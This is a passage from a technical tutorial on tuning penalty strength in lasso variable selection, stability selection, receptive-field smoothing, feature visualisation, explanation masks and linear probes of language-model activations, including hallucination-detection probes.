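Simulations show the same pattern at ordinary sample sizes. In *Consistent Selection of Tuning Parameters via Variable Selection Stability*, Sun, Wang and Fang (2012) simulated data with 10 to 28 variables, five of them real. The lasso tuned by ten-fold cross-validation selected exactly the right set in 10% of repeats with 100 examples and 10 variables, and in 4% with 800 examples and 28 variables. When the noise was low, all its mistakes were false inclusions. Cross-validated selection can therefore be a sensible first screen when effects are strong, as long as the researcher does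 not treat every selected variable as a finding.

### Removing the shrinkage

Since shrinkage causes the conflict in the orthogonal case, one remedy is to use the lasso only to select variables and then refit their weights by ordinary least squares. In the worked example, refitting replaces each shrunken weight by zⱼ, and the risk becomes

10 + 990 × 2[tφ(t) + Q(t)].

Refitting lowers the risk from 147 to 13 at t = 3.7, close to the 10 achievable by knowing the real variables in advance. At t = 1.95 it raises the risk from 61 to 291, because it also restores the noise weights to full size. Choosing λ by the ordinary lasso's held-out error and then refitting therefore makes prediction much worse here. If the researcher instead refits at every λ and compares the held-out errors of the refitted models, a strong penalty gives the lowest error, and the best penalty for prediction is nearly the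 best for selection.

The agreement depends on large effects. If the ten true weights were 3 instead of 10, a threshold of 3.7 would keep only two or three of them. A threshold of 1.95 would keep eight or nine, along with the same 51 noise variables. No threshold separates the true variables from the noise, whether or not the researcher refits.

Refitted weights can also be misleading when they are estimated on the same examples used to select the variables. A noise variable enters at t = 1.95 only if its least-squares weight exceeds 1.95 standard errors in absolute size, so the refitted weights of the 51 noise variables average 2.3 standard errors in absolute size. Most would pass a conventional significance test. Refitting on fresh examples avoids this bias.

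Zou's adaptive lasso reduces shrinkage within a single fit. It replaces the penalty λ|wⱼ| with λ|wⱼ|/|w̃ⱼ|, where w̃ⱼ is an initial estimate, so variables with large initial weights are penalised less. If the initial estimates in the worked example are the least-squares weights, a penalty that removes every weight up to 3.7 takes only about 1.4 off a weight of 10. For suitable λ, the adaptive lasso can achieve both support recovery and root-n consistency. In low-noise simulations by Sun and colleagues, cross-validation found the exact set in 66% to 74% of repeats with the adaptive lasso, compared with 4% to 10% with the ordinary lasso, so tuning for prediction still selected a wrong set at least a quarter of the time.

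### When correlations defeat every penalty

With correlated variables, the lasso may select the wrong set at every λ, even with unlimited data. To check whether this can happen, regress a noise variable k on the real variables and call the resulting weights bⱼₖ. The irrepresentable condition requires

|Σⱼ sign(wⱼ) bⱼₖ| < 1

for every noise variable k, where the sum runs over the real variables and wⱼ are their true weights. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, describe the condition as sufficient and almost necessary for the lasso to recover the support.

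Suppose two real variables are uncorrelated and have positive weights, and a noise variable has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If we ignore the label noise and fit the lasso to the two real variables alone, shrinkage leaves part of each effect unexplained. The product of the residuals with each real variable, summed over the examples, is then exactly t. The same product for the noise variable is 0.6t + 0.6t = 1.2t. A variable enters the lasso whenever this product would exceed t, so the noise variable enters however small t is. If one of the real weights were negative, the two contributions would cancel and the noise variable would stay out.

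If there is only one real variable, the sum is its correlation with the noise variable, so the condition holds unless the two are perfectly correlated. The two neurons in the opening example have a correlation of 0.95, so they satisfy the condition by a small margin, and more data will eventually identify the right one.

### Groups of similar variables and the elastic net

When several similar variables all carry the signal, the lasso often keeps one or two of them almost arbitrarily and drops the rest. It also cannot select more variables than there are examples. The elastic net addresses both problems by mixing the two penalties. In the form that Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *High-dimensional regression in practice*, use, the fit minimises

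(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − **w**·**x**ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ [α|wⱼ| + (1 − α)wⱼ²],

where α = 1 gives the lasso and α = 0 gives ridge regression.

Consider two variables with variance one, correlation ρ and positive fitted weights. At the minimum, the slope of the objective is zero for both weights. Subtracting one slope from the other cancels the L1 terms and leads to

|w₁ − w₂| ≤ s√(2(1 − ρ)) / (2λ(1 − α)),

where s is the root-mean-square residual. As the correlation approaches one, the two weights must become equal. For the lasso, α = 1 makes the denominator zero, so the bound places no limit on the difference.

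Sharing weight across a group of correlated variables helps only if most of the group matters. Wang and colleagues compared seven methods in 2,394 simulated scenarios, some with real gene-expression data as inputs. They scored each method's ranking of the variables by the area under the curve of true against false positives, counting at most 50 false positives. In one difficult setting, the variables came in blocks of 100, with a correlation of 0.9 inside each block. When five variables per block had real effects, the L2 term gave little or no advantage. When 40 did, ridge regression scored 0.42, an elastic net with α = 0.3 scored 0.13 and the lasso scored 0.07. A researcher who uses the elastic net therefore assumes that similar variables are likely to matter together, and cannot confirm that assumption from the fit.

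No method performed best in every setting. Wang and colleagues recommend the elastic net for finding as many real variables as possible among strongly correlated ones, although they still chose its λ by cross-validation. They recommend stability selection for keeping false positives low.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed stability selection to avoid dependence on a single λ. With the lasso as the underlying method, it works as follows:

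1. Choose a range of λ values.
2. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
3. Fit the lasso at every λ in the range and record which variables have non-zero weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 100 times, and compute the share of half-samples in which each variable was selected at each λ.
5. Keep every variable whose highest selection frequency over the range reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

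The method comes with a bound on mistakes. Let p be the number of variables, q the average number selected anywhere in the range on one half-sample, and V the number of noise variables in the final selection. Then

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

If the lasso is equally likely to select each noise variable, it selects a given one on a half-sample with probability at most q/p, and on both halves of a split with probability at most (q/p)². A variable that is selected on a share π of all half-samples must be selected on both halves in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. The probability that a noise variable meets this condition is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and multiplying by p gives the bound.

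For p = 1,000 and π = 0.9, the expected number of false selections is at most one if q = √(0.8 × 1,000) ≈ 28. The researcher therefore stops lowering λ on each half-sample once 28 variables have entered the model. Allowing 50 variables raises the bound to about 3. If π is lowered to 0.6, q must fall to 14 to keep the bound at one. Unlike a theoretical choice of λ, these calculations do not require knowing the noise level of the labels.

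The bound assumes that the noise variables are exchangeable, meaning that all are equally likely to be selected. A noise variable that closely resembles a real one breaks this assumption. Meinshausen and Bühlmann accept that the assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for real data, but report that the bound worked well in their tests. In one test, they looked for direct links between 160 genes and set the bound at 30 false links out of 12,720 possible ones. When they shuffled each gene's values independently to remove any real links, the method selected very few links or none.

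They also tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, predicting its production of vitamin B2 from the activity of 4,088 genes. They kept six genes intact and shuffled the other 4,082 across samples, which turned them into known noise. The model chosen by cross-validation contained 14 of the shuffled genes, and no value of λ selected all six intact genes without also selecting many shuffled ones. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all intact. The six intact genes came from the 200 most associated with vitamin production, so the test shows that stability selection can separate associated genes from noise, but not that it finds the genes that cause production.

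A variant called the randomised lasso ranked all six intact genes above every shuffled one. On each fit, it divides the penalty on each variable by a random number between a chosen minimum and 1. This can exclude noise variables that violate the irrepresentable condition. In the earlier example, with its correlations of 0.6, suppose each variable's penalty is equally likely to be normal or doubled. The noise variable enters whenever its own penalty is normal, but when its penalty is doubled, it enters only if the penalties on both real variables are doubled too. Its selection frequency therefore falls from 100% to 62.5%. A threshold of 0.7 or more would exclude it, but a threshold of 0.6 would not. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that stability selection with the randomised lasso can recover the support when the irrepresentable condition fails, given a weaker condition on the correlations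 and sufficiently large effects.

Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. If the lasso picks one of two equivalent variables at random, each is selected about 50% of the time and both fall below the threshold, even though the lasso always selects one of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that the researcher can instead count how often at least one member of a group is selected, but this requires choosing the groups.

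They found that results changed little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. In *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection*, Huang, Muller and Tarr (2025) show a case where the best threshold lies outside that range, and argue that weak signals or small samples can give real variables low selection frequencies. As an alternative, they first mismatch the inputs and labels to measure how often pure noise is selected. They then discard variables whose selection frequencies fall below the 95th percentile of those noise frequencies, and look for a natural break among the rest.

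### Choosing λ by stability

Stability selection produces a set of variables directly. Sun and colleagues use the same idea to choose λ for an ordinary lasso or a similar method:

1. Split the examples at random into two halves.
2. Fit the model to each half with the same λ and list the selected variables.
3. Compute Cohen's kappa, κ = (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the share of variables that both lists treat alike and e is the share expected by chance for lists of those lengths.
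4. Average κ over repeated splits, and do the same for every λ.
5. Choose the smallest λ whose average is at least 90% of the highest.

Suppose there are 100 variables and each half selects ten, with eight in common. The lists agree on those eight and on the 88 that neither selects, so a = 0.96. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, which gives κ = 0.14/0.18 ≈ 0.78.

A weakness of choosing by stability is that selecting no variables is perfectly stable, and so is selecting all of them. In both cases e = 1 and the formula for κ becomes 0/0. Sun and colleagues set κ to −1 in these cases because they assume that at least one variable matters but not all do. Their method therefore cannot support the conclusion that no variable carries the signal.

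A less extreme version of the problem remains under this definition. If a few effects are much larger than the rest, a strong penalty that keeps only those will select the same variables on every split. The 90% rule in step 5 can keep some weaker effects, but Fang and colleagues (the same three researchers) wanted to avoid this extra setting. Their criterion, PASS, divides the average kappa by the cross-validated error and chooses the λ with the highest ratio, so a model that omits important variables has a lower ratio because it predicts poorly.

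BIC, a common alternative to held-out validation, minimises the logarithm of the average training error plus (log n)/n for each non-zero weight, where n is the number of training examples. The researchers tested both methods on the same simulation, in which three of eight variables affected the outcome. The table gives the percentage of 100 repeats in which the lasso selected exactly those three.

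| Examples | Cross-validation | BIC | Kappa | PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9% | 26% | 63% | 45% |
| 60 | 14% | 32% | 81% | 49% |
| 80 | 8% | 38% | 89% | 60% |

The irrepresentable condition holds here, with a largest sum of about 0.67, so correlations do not explain cross-validation's failures. PASS also did worse than kappa alone because all three effects were strong, which made its protection against omissions unnecessary. That protection matters more when effects are weak. In a noisier simulation with 100 examples and five real variables, the kappa method dropped 0.57 of the real variables on average, compared with 0.20 for cross-validation.

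Sometimes no penalty gives a stable selection. In *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, Nouraie and Muller (2024) measure how well the selected variables agree across many half-samples, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. They choose the smallest λ that reaches 0.75. In simulations with two real variables among 500, the cross-validated λ scored below 0.4, which they class as poor. It still selected both real variables almost every time, so the instability came from noise variables that changed between half-samples. On two real data sets with more than 3,000 genes and at most 120 samples, no λ reached 0.75. They instead used the smallest λ within one standard deviation of the highest stability, where the scores settled at about 0.2 and 0.15.

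A high score can also accompany a wrong selection. Sun and colleagues justify their method with a theorem that assumes some range of λ selects exactly the real variables. The noise variable with correlations of 0.6 breaks this assumption. With enough data, the lasso selects it along with the two real variables on every half-sample, so the lists agree perfectly even though they all include the noise variable.

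## Smoothness penalties: estimating what a unit responds to

Unlike the lasso, a smoothness penalty depends on the order of the variables. It assumes that if one pixel excites a unit, its neighbours probably do too. Researchers use it to estimate the unit's receptive field, the input pattern that drives it. When the unit is a living neuron, they can choose the penalty's strength in the usual way, by measuring error on held-out responses. Artificial units give noiseless responses, which changes what held-out error measures. Some popular pictures of what these units respond to have no held-out error to compute.

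### Why the raw estimate is speckled

The classical experiment shows a unit many images of white noise, in which every pixel varies independently, and records each response. The simplest estimate averages the images, weighted by response:

**ŵ** = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ**x**ᵢ.

Neuroscientists call this the spike-triggered average, after the electrical spikes of living neurons. A pixel that excites the unit tends to be bright when the response is strong, so its weight is positive. The weight of a pixel with no influence should average out to zero, but with limited data it never quite does. Suppose that the response is **w**·**x** plus noise of variance σ², and that the pixels are normally distributed with variance one. The estimate for pixel j then has variance

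(Σₖ wₖ² + wⱼ² + σ²) / n.

Only σ² comes from noise in the response, and the rest comes from variation in the images, including chance correlations between pixel j and the others. The errors in neighbouring pixels are almost unrelated, so the map looks speckled.

Least squares, **ŵ** = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ**y** with one image per row of X, corrects for correlations between pixels. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that it is equivalent to a "whitened" spike-triggered average. It also works for natural images, where correlations between neighbouring pixels distort the plain average. But it cannot remove the noise in the responses, and Huang and colleagues point out that it amplifies noise at spatial frequencies where the images have little power.

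### Speckle against blur

A common smoothness penalty uses second differences. For a row of pixels, the fit minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − **w**·**x**ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ (wⱼ₋₁ − 2wⱼ + wⱼ₊₁)².

Unlike the first-difference penalty, this one is zero for a straight ramp, while an isolated spike of height 1 has a penalty of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. As λ grows, the map approaches a straight line. More generally, a penalty on the n-th derivative leads to a polynomial of degree n − 1 (*Resolving features and derivatives in noisy data using weighted Whittaker-Henderson smoothing*, 2025). For a surface w(s, t), Rao and Reimherr (2021), in *Modern Non-Linear Function-on-Function Regression*, integrate the square of ∂²w/∂s² + ∂²w/∂t². This penalty is zero for some curved surfaces, such as the saddle s² − t², because the two curvatures cancel.

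In a small example, 12 pixels are arranged in a ring, so there are no edges. Five neighbouring pixels have true weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and the other seven have weights of zero. The researcher records 100 responses with noise variance 400, and the pixels are exactly uncorrelated with variance one in this sample. Each raw weight then has a standard error of √(400/100) = 2. The penalty multiplies a pattern of spatial frequency ω in the raw map by 1/(1 + λ(2 − 2 cos ω)²), so broad patterns shrink little, while a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel is divided by 1 + 16λ.

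| λ | Average weight at the peak | Speckle (standard deviation of each weight) | Squared error from blur, all pixels | Total squared error in the map | Expected held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 48 | 448 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 27 | 427 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 19 | 419 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.75 | 20 | 26 | 426 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 41 | 45 | 445 |

Of these five values, λ = 1 predicts best and roughly halves the speckle. It also lowers the peak by a quarter and gives an average weight of 0.6 to pixels three steps away, where the true weight is zero. On the far side of the ring the average weight dips to −0.2, which falsely suggests a faint inhibitory region. A researcher who wants to measure the width of the field may therefore prefer a weaker penalty than the one with the lowest held-out error. Held-out error is also not very sensitive to λ. Raising λ from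 1 to 10 increases the error by less than 2% but reduces the peak by more than a third.

Cross-validation and generalised cross-validation can both choose λ here, but smoothing software often maximises the marginal likelihood instead. *The Mixed-Sparse-Smooth-Model Toolbox (MSSM)* (Krause, Borst and van Rij, 2025) treats a quadratic roughness penalty as a normal prior and averages the likelihood over that prior. This gives the probability of the observed data for each λ, and the software picks the λ with the highest probability. *Whittaker–Henderson smoothing revisited* (2023) uses the same criterion for difference penalties. Maximising the marginal likelihood needs no held-out data, but it relies on the prior describing the map reasonably well.

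### Splines for biological neurons

Neuroscientists have used the marginal likelihood with priors for smooth and localised receptive fields. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of weights, which makes large maps slow to estimate. Huang and colleagues instead write the map as **w** = S**b**, where the columns of S are natural cubic splines, smooth curves made of cubic pieces. In their simulated map, 108 coefficients replace 1,200 weights. For a linear unit, the fit minimises

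(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − **x**ᵢ·S**b**)² + λ Σₖ |bₖ|.

This objective has no roughness term. The basis itself makes the map smooth, and using fewer basis functions makes it smoother. The L1 penalty sets some coefficients to zero, which helps confine the map to the region that matters.

Huang and colleagues chose these settings in stages for two retinal cells, one from a salamander and one from a mouse. They fitted each model to ten minutes of recording, used another two minutes for validation, and tested it on four further two-minute segments. They first fitted maps without the L1 penalty and kept the number of basis functions that gave the best validation predictions. For the salamander cell this was nine in each of three dimensions, so 729 coefficients described 12,500 weights. They then tried L1 strengths from 0.5 upwards in steps of 0.1, stopping when validation performance fell. They also used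 the same two minutes of validation data to choose which step of gradient descent to keep. This search is fast, but it doesn't compare all combinations, and because the validation recording is short, a chance dip in performance can end the search too soon.

In simulations of a linear unit, the spline estimates with L1 were closer to the true map than the marginal-likelihood estimates at every amount of data tested. On both retinal cells, the spline models with L1 predicted test responses better than models with L1 and a separate weight for each pixel. The gain was less obvious for a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, for which the training data contained many more spikes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the data were good enough to produce a reasonable map without the splines, although they may also have used too few filters for that neuron.

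Splines are a poor choice when the true field is only one pixel wide or changes sharply over time. If validation performance is still rising when there are as many basis functions as pixels, the field may be too sharp for splines, and the researcher should consider dropping the basis.

Splines also make a poor fit harder to spot, because the map still looks smooth, whereas a poor pixel-by-pixel fit looks noisy. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend two further checks: a significance test of whether all the weights could be zero, and a comparison of the map's validation predictions with those it makes after the stimulus has been shuffled in time. The checks can disagree. With little data or strong noise, a simulated map can fail the significance test but still predict better than chance. One spline map of the mouse cell was also non-significant but looked reasonable, and Huang and colleagues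 conclude that a map should not be judged by its p-value alone.

The map's appearance is weak evidence, because the basis makes almost any fit look plausible. The p-value is also limited, because its standard errors don't account for the L1 penalty or the search over settings. Shuffling tests prediction more directly, but a map with the wrong shape can still pass.

### Artificial units have no noise to average out

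An artificial unit normally responds the same way to the same input, and a researcher can query it as often as computing time allows. Borji and Lin passed a million white-noise images through a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, then averaged the images that it assigned to each digit. The averages began to resemble digits after about 10,000 images.

Let f(**x**) be the response of such a unit and **w*** the linear map that best approximates it. If the pixels are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, and the average response is subtracted, the expected held-out error is

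E(f(**x**) − **w***·**x**)² + Σⱼ (ŵⱼ − w*ⱼ)².

The first term is the mismatch, the part of the response that no linear map can reproduce. Neither more data nor a better λ can reduce it. The second term is the error in estimating **w***. In a small sample, the mismatch acts much like noise and produces speckle, so some smoothing can help. With more queries, the speckle fades but the blur from any fixed λ remains, so the best λ falls towards zero.

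Suppose a unit computes max(0, **u**·**x**) for an image of 784 normally distributed pixels, where **u** has length one. The best linear map is **u**/2, which explains 73% of the variance of the response. For a ridge penalty, the earlier rule (the number of weights divided by the number of examples, times the ratio of noise variance to signal variance) gives a best λ of about 0.03 for 10,000 queries and 0.0003 for a million. With a million queries and no penalty, the total squared error in the map is about 0.00007, while the squared length of the map is 0.25. The held-out error is still 27% of the variance, because a linear map cannot reproduce the unit's cut-off at zero. A researcher who mistook this error for noise and smoothed more heavily would blur a map that was already accurate. Reducing the error requires a richer model of the unit, such as one that includes the cut-off.

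The best λ depends strongly on the shape of the unit's response. If a unit is exactly linear, there is no mismatch, and least squares with λ = 0 recovers all 784 weights from 784 linearly independent inputs. If it computes |**u**·**x**|, the best linear map is zero, because inputs along **u** and −**u** produce equal responses, so their effects cancel. Held-out error is then lowest with the strongest penalty and a blank map, even though the unit responds only to the direction **u**. Spike-triggered covariance, which measures how the spread of the inputs changes with the response, can find such directions.

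Much of the speckle in a map made from a short recording of a living cell is probably noise. But if speckle persists in an artificial unit's map after a million queries, it is more likely to be part of how the unit responds to those inputs, and smoothing it away removes information. The penalty matters again when the inputs come from a limited collection of photographs or text, because repeating an input reveals nothing new.

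The best linear map also depends on which inputs the researcher uses. Borji and Lin fed a million noise images built from wavelet patterns to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network, ResNet-152, assigned none of the noise images to 564 of the classes, so the method gave no map for those classes. For digits, they found about 100 images were enough when a generative network produced noise with faint digit-like structure. However, an average can only combine shapes already in the images, so its resemblance to a digit is then weaker evidence about the classifier.

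Resemblance to a digit can also be a poor guide to how informative a map is. Borji and Lin used their white-noise averages as templates and assigned each test digit to the best match. The recognisable averages from the convolutional network classified 25.8% of the digits correctly. Those from a logistic regression did not look like digits, yet they classified 47.6% correctly. The comparison is loose because the maps describe different classifiers.

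### Penalties on pictures

Another way to study an artificial unit is to search for an input that excites it strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing this method, activation maximisation. The researcher freezes the network's weights, starts from a random image **x** and changes its pixels to maximise

a(**x**) − λR(**x**),

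where a(**x**) is the unit's response and R is a penalty on the image. Without a penalty, the result is often a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person.

Total variation is a common choice for R. In its simplest form, it adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it happens in one step or in ten steps of 0.1, so total variation discourages speckle but allows sharp edges. A penalty on squared differences would add 1 for the single step but only 0.1 for the ten smaller ones, and so favour blurred edges.

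*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists a 2013 penalty on the size of pixel values, followed in 2015 by total variation, blurring, small random shifts and a penalty based on patches of real images. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) still gives total variation as a standard example.

Held-out validation cannot choose λ for these pictures, because activation maximisation makes no predictions to compare with new responses. It produces one image, and the network's response to that image can be computed exactly. If the search finds the true maximum, that response is always highest at λ = 0. The method provides no held-out score that improves with moderate smoothing and then gets worse.

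Researchers therefore often judge the settings by eye. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) fixes λ at 10 throughout and describes experimenting with regularisation techniques and parameters to obtain meaningful pictures. The choice matters because different regularisation gives significantly different images, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

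### Explanation masks and the fixed area

An explanation mask marks the parts of one image that a network's output depends on. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a value mᵤ between 0, which blurs it, and 1, which leaves it intact. They then look for a small blurred region that removes the evidence for a class, by minimising

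λ₁ Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ) + λ₂ Σᵤ |∇mᵤ|^β + p(**m**).

Here p(**m**) is the probability the network assigns to the class after blurring, averaged over small random shifts. The first term is an L1 penalty on the blurred area, and the second is a form of total variation that penalises changes between neighbouring mask values. The defaults are λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3. With this β, spreading an edge over four equal steps reduces its penalty from 1 to 4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16, so soft edges are penalised less than sharp ones.

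Fong and Vedaldi added the smoothness term and the shifts because masks optimised with the simpler objective tend to exploit quirks of the network. In one example, a mask lowers the probability with swirls along the rim of a cup. But they also noticed that their method failed to highlight very small objects, which they attribute to the L1 and total-variation penalties.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that response, area and smoothness are "not commensurate". Different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Their alternative works as follows:

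1. Fix the share of the image that stays visible, for example 10%.
2. Consider only masks from a family with a guaranteed minimum smoothness.
3. Find the mask of that area that gives the highest class score.
4. Repeat for other areas, and report the smallest one whose score reaches a target, such as the score of the whole image.

The algorithm still contains a multiplier λ, on a term that measures how far the mask is from the required area. To meet the area constraint almost exactly, Fong and colleagues make λ as large as the numerical method allows, and its exact value has little effect on the mask. The remaining setting is the mask's area, and "10% of the image" is easier to interpret than λ₁ = 0.0001. Some sparse autoencoders similarly fix the number of active latents. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still describes the area constraint as a way to avoid sensitivity to λ.

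The researcher must still choose the smoothness of the masks, the type of blur, the areas to try and the target score, although Fong and colleagues claim to have removed all tunable settings from the optimisation. The reported area is the smallest sufficient one only among those tried, and only if the search found the best mask for each area.

The same method can select components inside a network. Fong and colleagues applied it to a layer with 528 channels (a channel holds one filter's responses across the image), using one mask value per channel and no smoothness requirement. For one image, 25 channels were enough to preserve the class score. The method selects a sparse set of channels and directly tests whether they are sufficient, but it doesn't rule out that other channels would also work.

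### When a plausible picture is not faithful

A prior that favours natural-looking images can make a result readable whether or not it describes the network well. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls the regularisation in activation maximisation a "pre-interpretation", because it expresses what the network has learned in terms of natural images. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) says that the core of Fong and Vedaldi's mask method is to lower the class probability by blurring a small area, but that smoothing and other optimisation tricks are key to its visually compelling results.

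Comparing a mask with held-out human annotations measures how well it locates the object, which may not be what the network relies on. Fong and Vedaldi made this comparison on held-out images to choose the threshold that turns a mask into a box around an object. For one image labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They edited the image by hand and confirmed that removing the spoon lowered the score more than removing the jar. A mask tuned to match human boxes might have hidden the network's reliance on the spoon.

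Direct edits like these test a specific claim about the network. Fong and Vedaldi also simplified their masks and used them to edit 5,000 images with blur, constant colour and random noise. All three types of edit quickly lowered the class scores, so the masks did not depend on the type used to find them. This check resembles held-out validation, although it tests the same network on the same images used to make the masks.

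Another check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. If the picture barely changes, it mostly reflects the input image and the prior. Fong and colleagues report that their masks changed significantly under this test. The masks therefore depend on what the network learned, but a mask could pass the test and still mark the wrong pixels.

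## Dense probes: how the penalty changes the direction found

A probe predicts labels, so researchers can always test it on new examples, unlike a picture of a unit's preferred input, which has no held-out error. Most probes are dense, meaning they give a weight to every neuron in the layer, and most use an L2 penalty to keep those weights small. The penalty also rotates the weight vector, so probes trained with different values of the penalty strength λ can find different directions for the same concept.

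### Two limiting directions

Let pᵢ be the probability that an L2-penalised logistic probe assigns to the concept being present in example i. At the minimum of the objective, the slope is zero for every weight and for the offset, which gives

2λ**w** = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)**a**ᵢ and Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probe's error on it. As λ grows, the weights shrink to zero and the probe assigns the same probability to every example. The second condition forces that probability to equal the share of examples with the concept. If n₁ examples have the concept, n₀ do not, and **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ are their average activations, the first condition becomes

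**w** ≈ (n₁n₀ / 2λn)(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀).

As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches the difference of class means. Some software also penalises the offset, and the direction then approaches that of n₁**μ**₁ − n₀**μ**₀ instead. With unequal classes, this vector lies partly along the average activation, which is unrelated to the concept.

With thousands of neurons and a few hundred examples, a linear boundary can nearly always separate the classes perfectly. When it can, lengthening **w** keeps lowering the loss, so its length r grows without limit as λ falls towards zero. Once r is large, an example at distance m on the correct side of the boundary contributes about exp(−rm) to the loss, so the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of it. The best direction therefore keeps those examples as far from the boundary as possible. This is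 the maximum-margin direction, which a support vector machine also finds, and it depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

If the classes overlap, the weights stay finite at λ = 0. For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ and plentiful data, these weights point along the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀), which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class.

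A layer of two neurons shows how far apart the limits can be. In four examples with the concept, neuron 2 always has the value 1, while neuron 1 has the value 4 in three of them and 0 in the fourth. Four examples without the concept have the same values with the signs reversed. Minimising the summed loss gives these weights:

| λ | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Angle from neuron 1's axis |
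|---|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | Towards 0 | Towards 0 | 18° |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 19° |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 23° |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 41° |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.72 | 65° |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 3.42 | 75° |
| 0.0001 | 1.09 | 7.26 | 81° |
| Towards 0 | Towards infinity | Towards infinity | 90° |

The difference of means gives more weight to neuron 1, which usually differs more between the classes. The maximum-margin direction uses only neuron 2, whose difference is smaller but present in every example. All these probes classify the eight examples perfectly, so accuracy and AUC give no basis for choosing between them.

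On new data, the better direction depends on how the data has changed. If independent normal noise with variance one affects both neurons, the maximum-margin direction misclassifies 16% of examples and the difference of means 9%. If neuron 1 instead switches at random between 4 and −4, the difference of means does no better than guessing, while the maximum-margin direction makes no mistakes. Choosing the penalty by validation gives the compromise between the two directions that performs best on the validation data.

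### Hallucination probes and the default penalty

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much this choice matters for detecting false statements by language models. They presented three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with correct and hallucinated answers from three datasets, and probed the activation at the last token. The average AUC over the nine combinations was:

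| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 |
| Logistic, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic, L2 with C = 0.001 | 0.952 |

Shrinkage LDA pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a multiple of the identity matrix, then computes the Fisher direction. More shrinkage moves this direction towards the difference of means, much as a larger λ does. The best probe lies between the two extremes, but how much the penalty helps is uncertain, because an appendix gives 0.950 for an unpenalised probe in another experiment.

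The evidence against a weak penalty is clearer. In a sweep on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, C = 0.001 gave the best result on all three datasets. On instruction-tuned models, changing C from scikit-learn's default of 1 to 0.001 raised the average AUC from 0.935 to 0.957 at the best layer and from 0.889 to 0.921 at the last layer. Averaging the probes of five layers added only 0.002 to the score of the best single layer in the main experiment. Researchers comparing probing methods can therefore easily mistake the effect of an untuned penalty for a difference between methods.

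With few labels, the probe needs an even tighter constraint. A method restricted to three directions, the first being the difference of means, beat the full logistic probe with 200 examples or fewer, while the full probe was better with 500 or more.

Lee and colleagues also removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations and found that AUC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on a mean shift, but the two conditions above guarantee this collapse for any linear probe, whatever the concept or network. When the class means are equal, **w** = 0 satisfies both conditions at every λ, and because the objective is convex, no other weights can do better. The AUC of 0.834 from the difference of means alone is more informative.

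The effect of C = 0.001 depends on the scale of the activations and the number of examples, so the value does not transfer directly to other settings. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) used C = 1 for probes of eight image models used in pathology, after scaling every activation vector to length one. The probes were under-confident in 252 of 288 combinations of model, dataset and number of labels. Confident predictions from such short vectors require large weights, which C = 1 probably penalises strongly. In a sweep of five values of C, the ranking of the models by AUC stayed fairly stable (rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking at C = 1). The ranking by calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, changed almost completely (correlation of 0.02).

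### A comparison on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest tests of validation-based probe selection. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a sentence is grammatical. They probed the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

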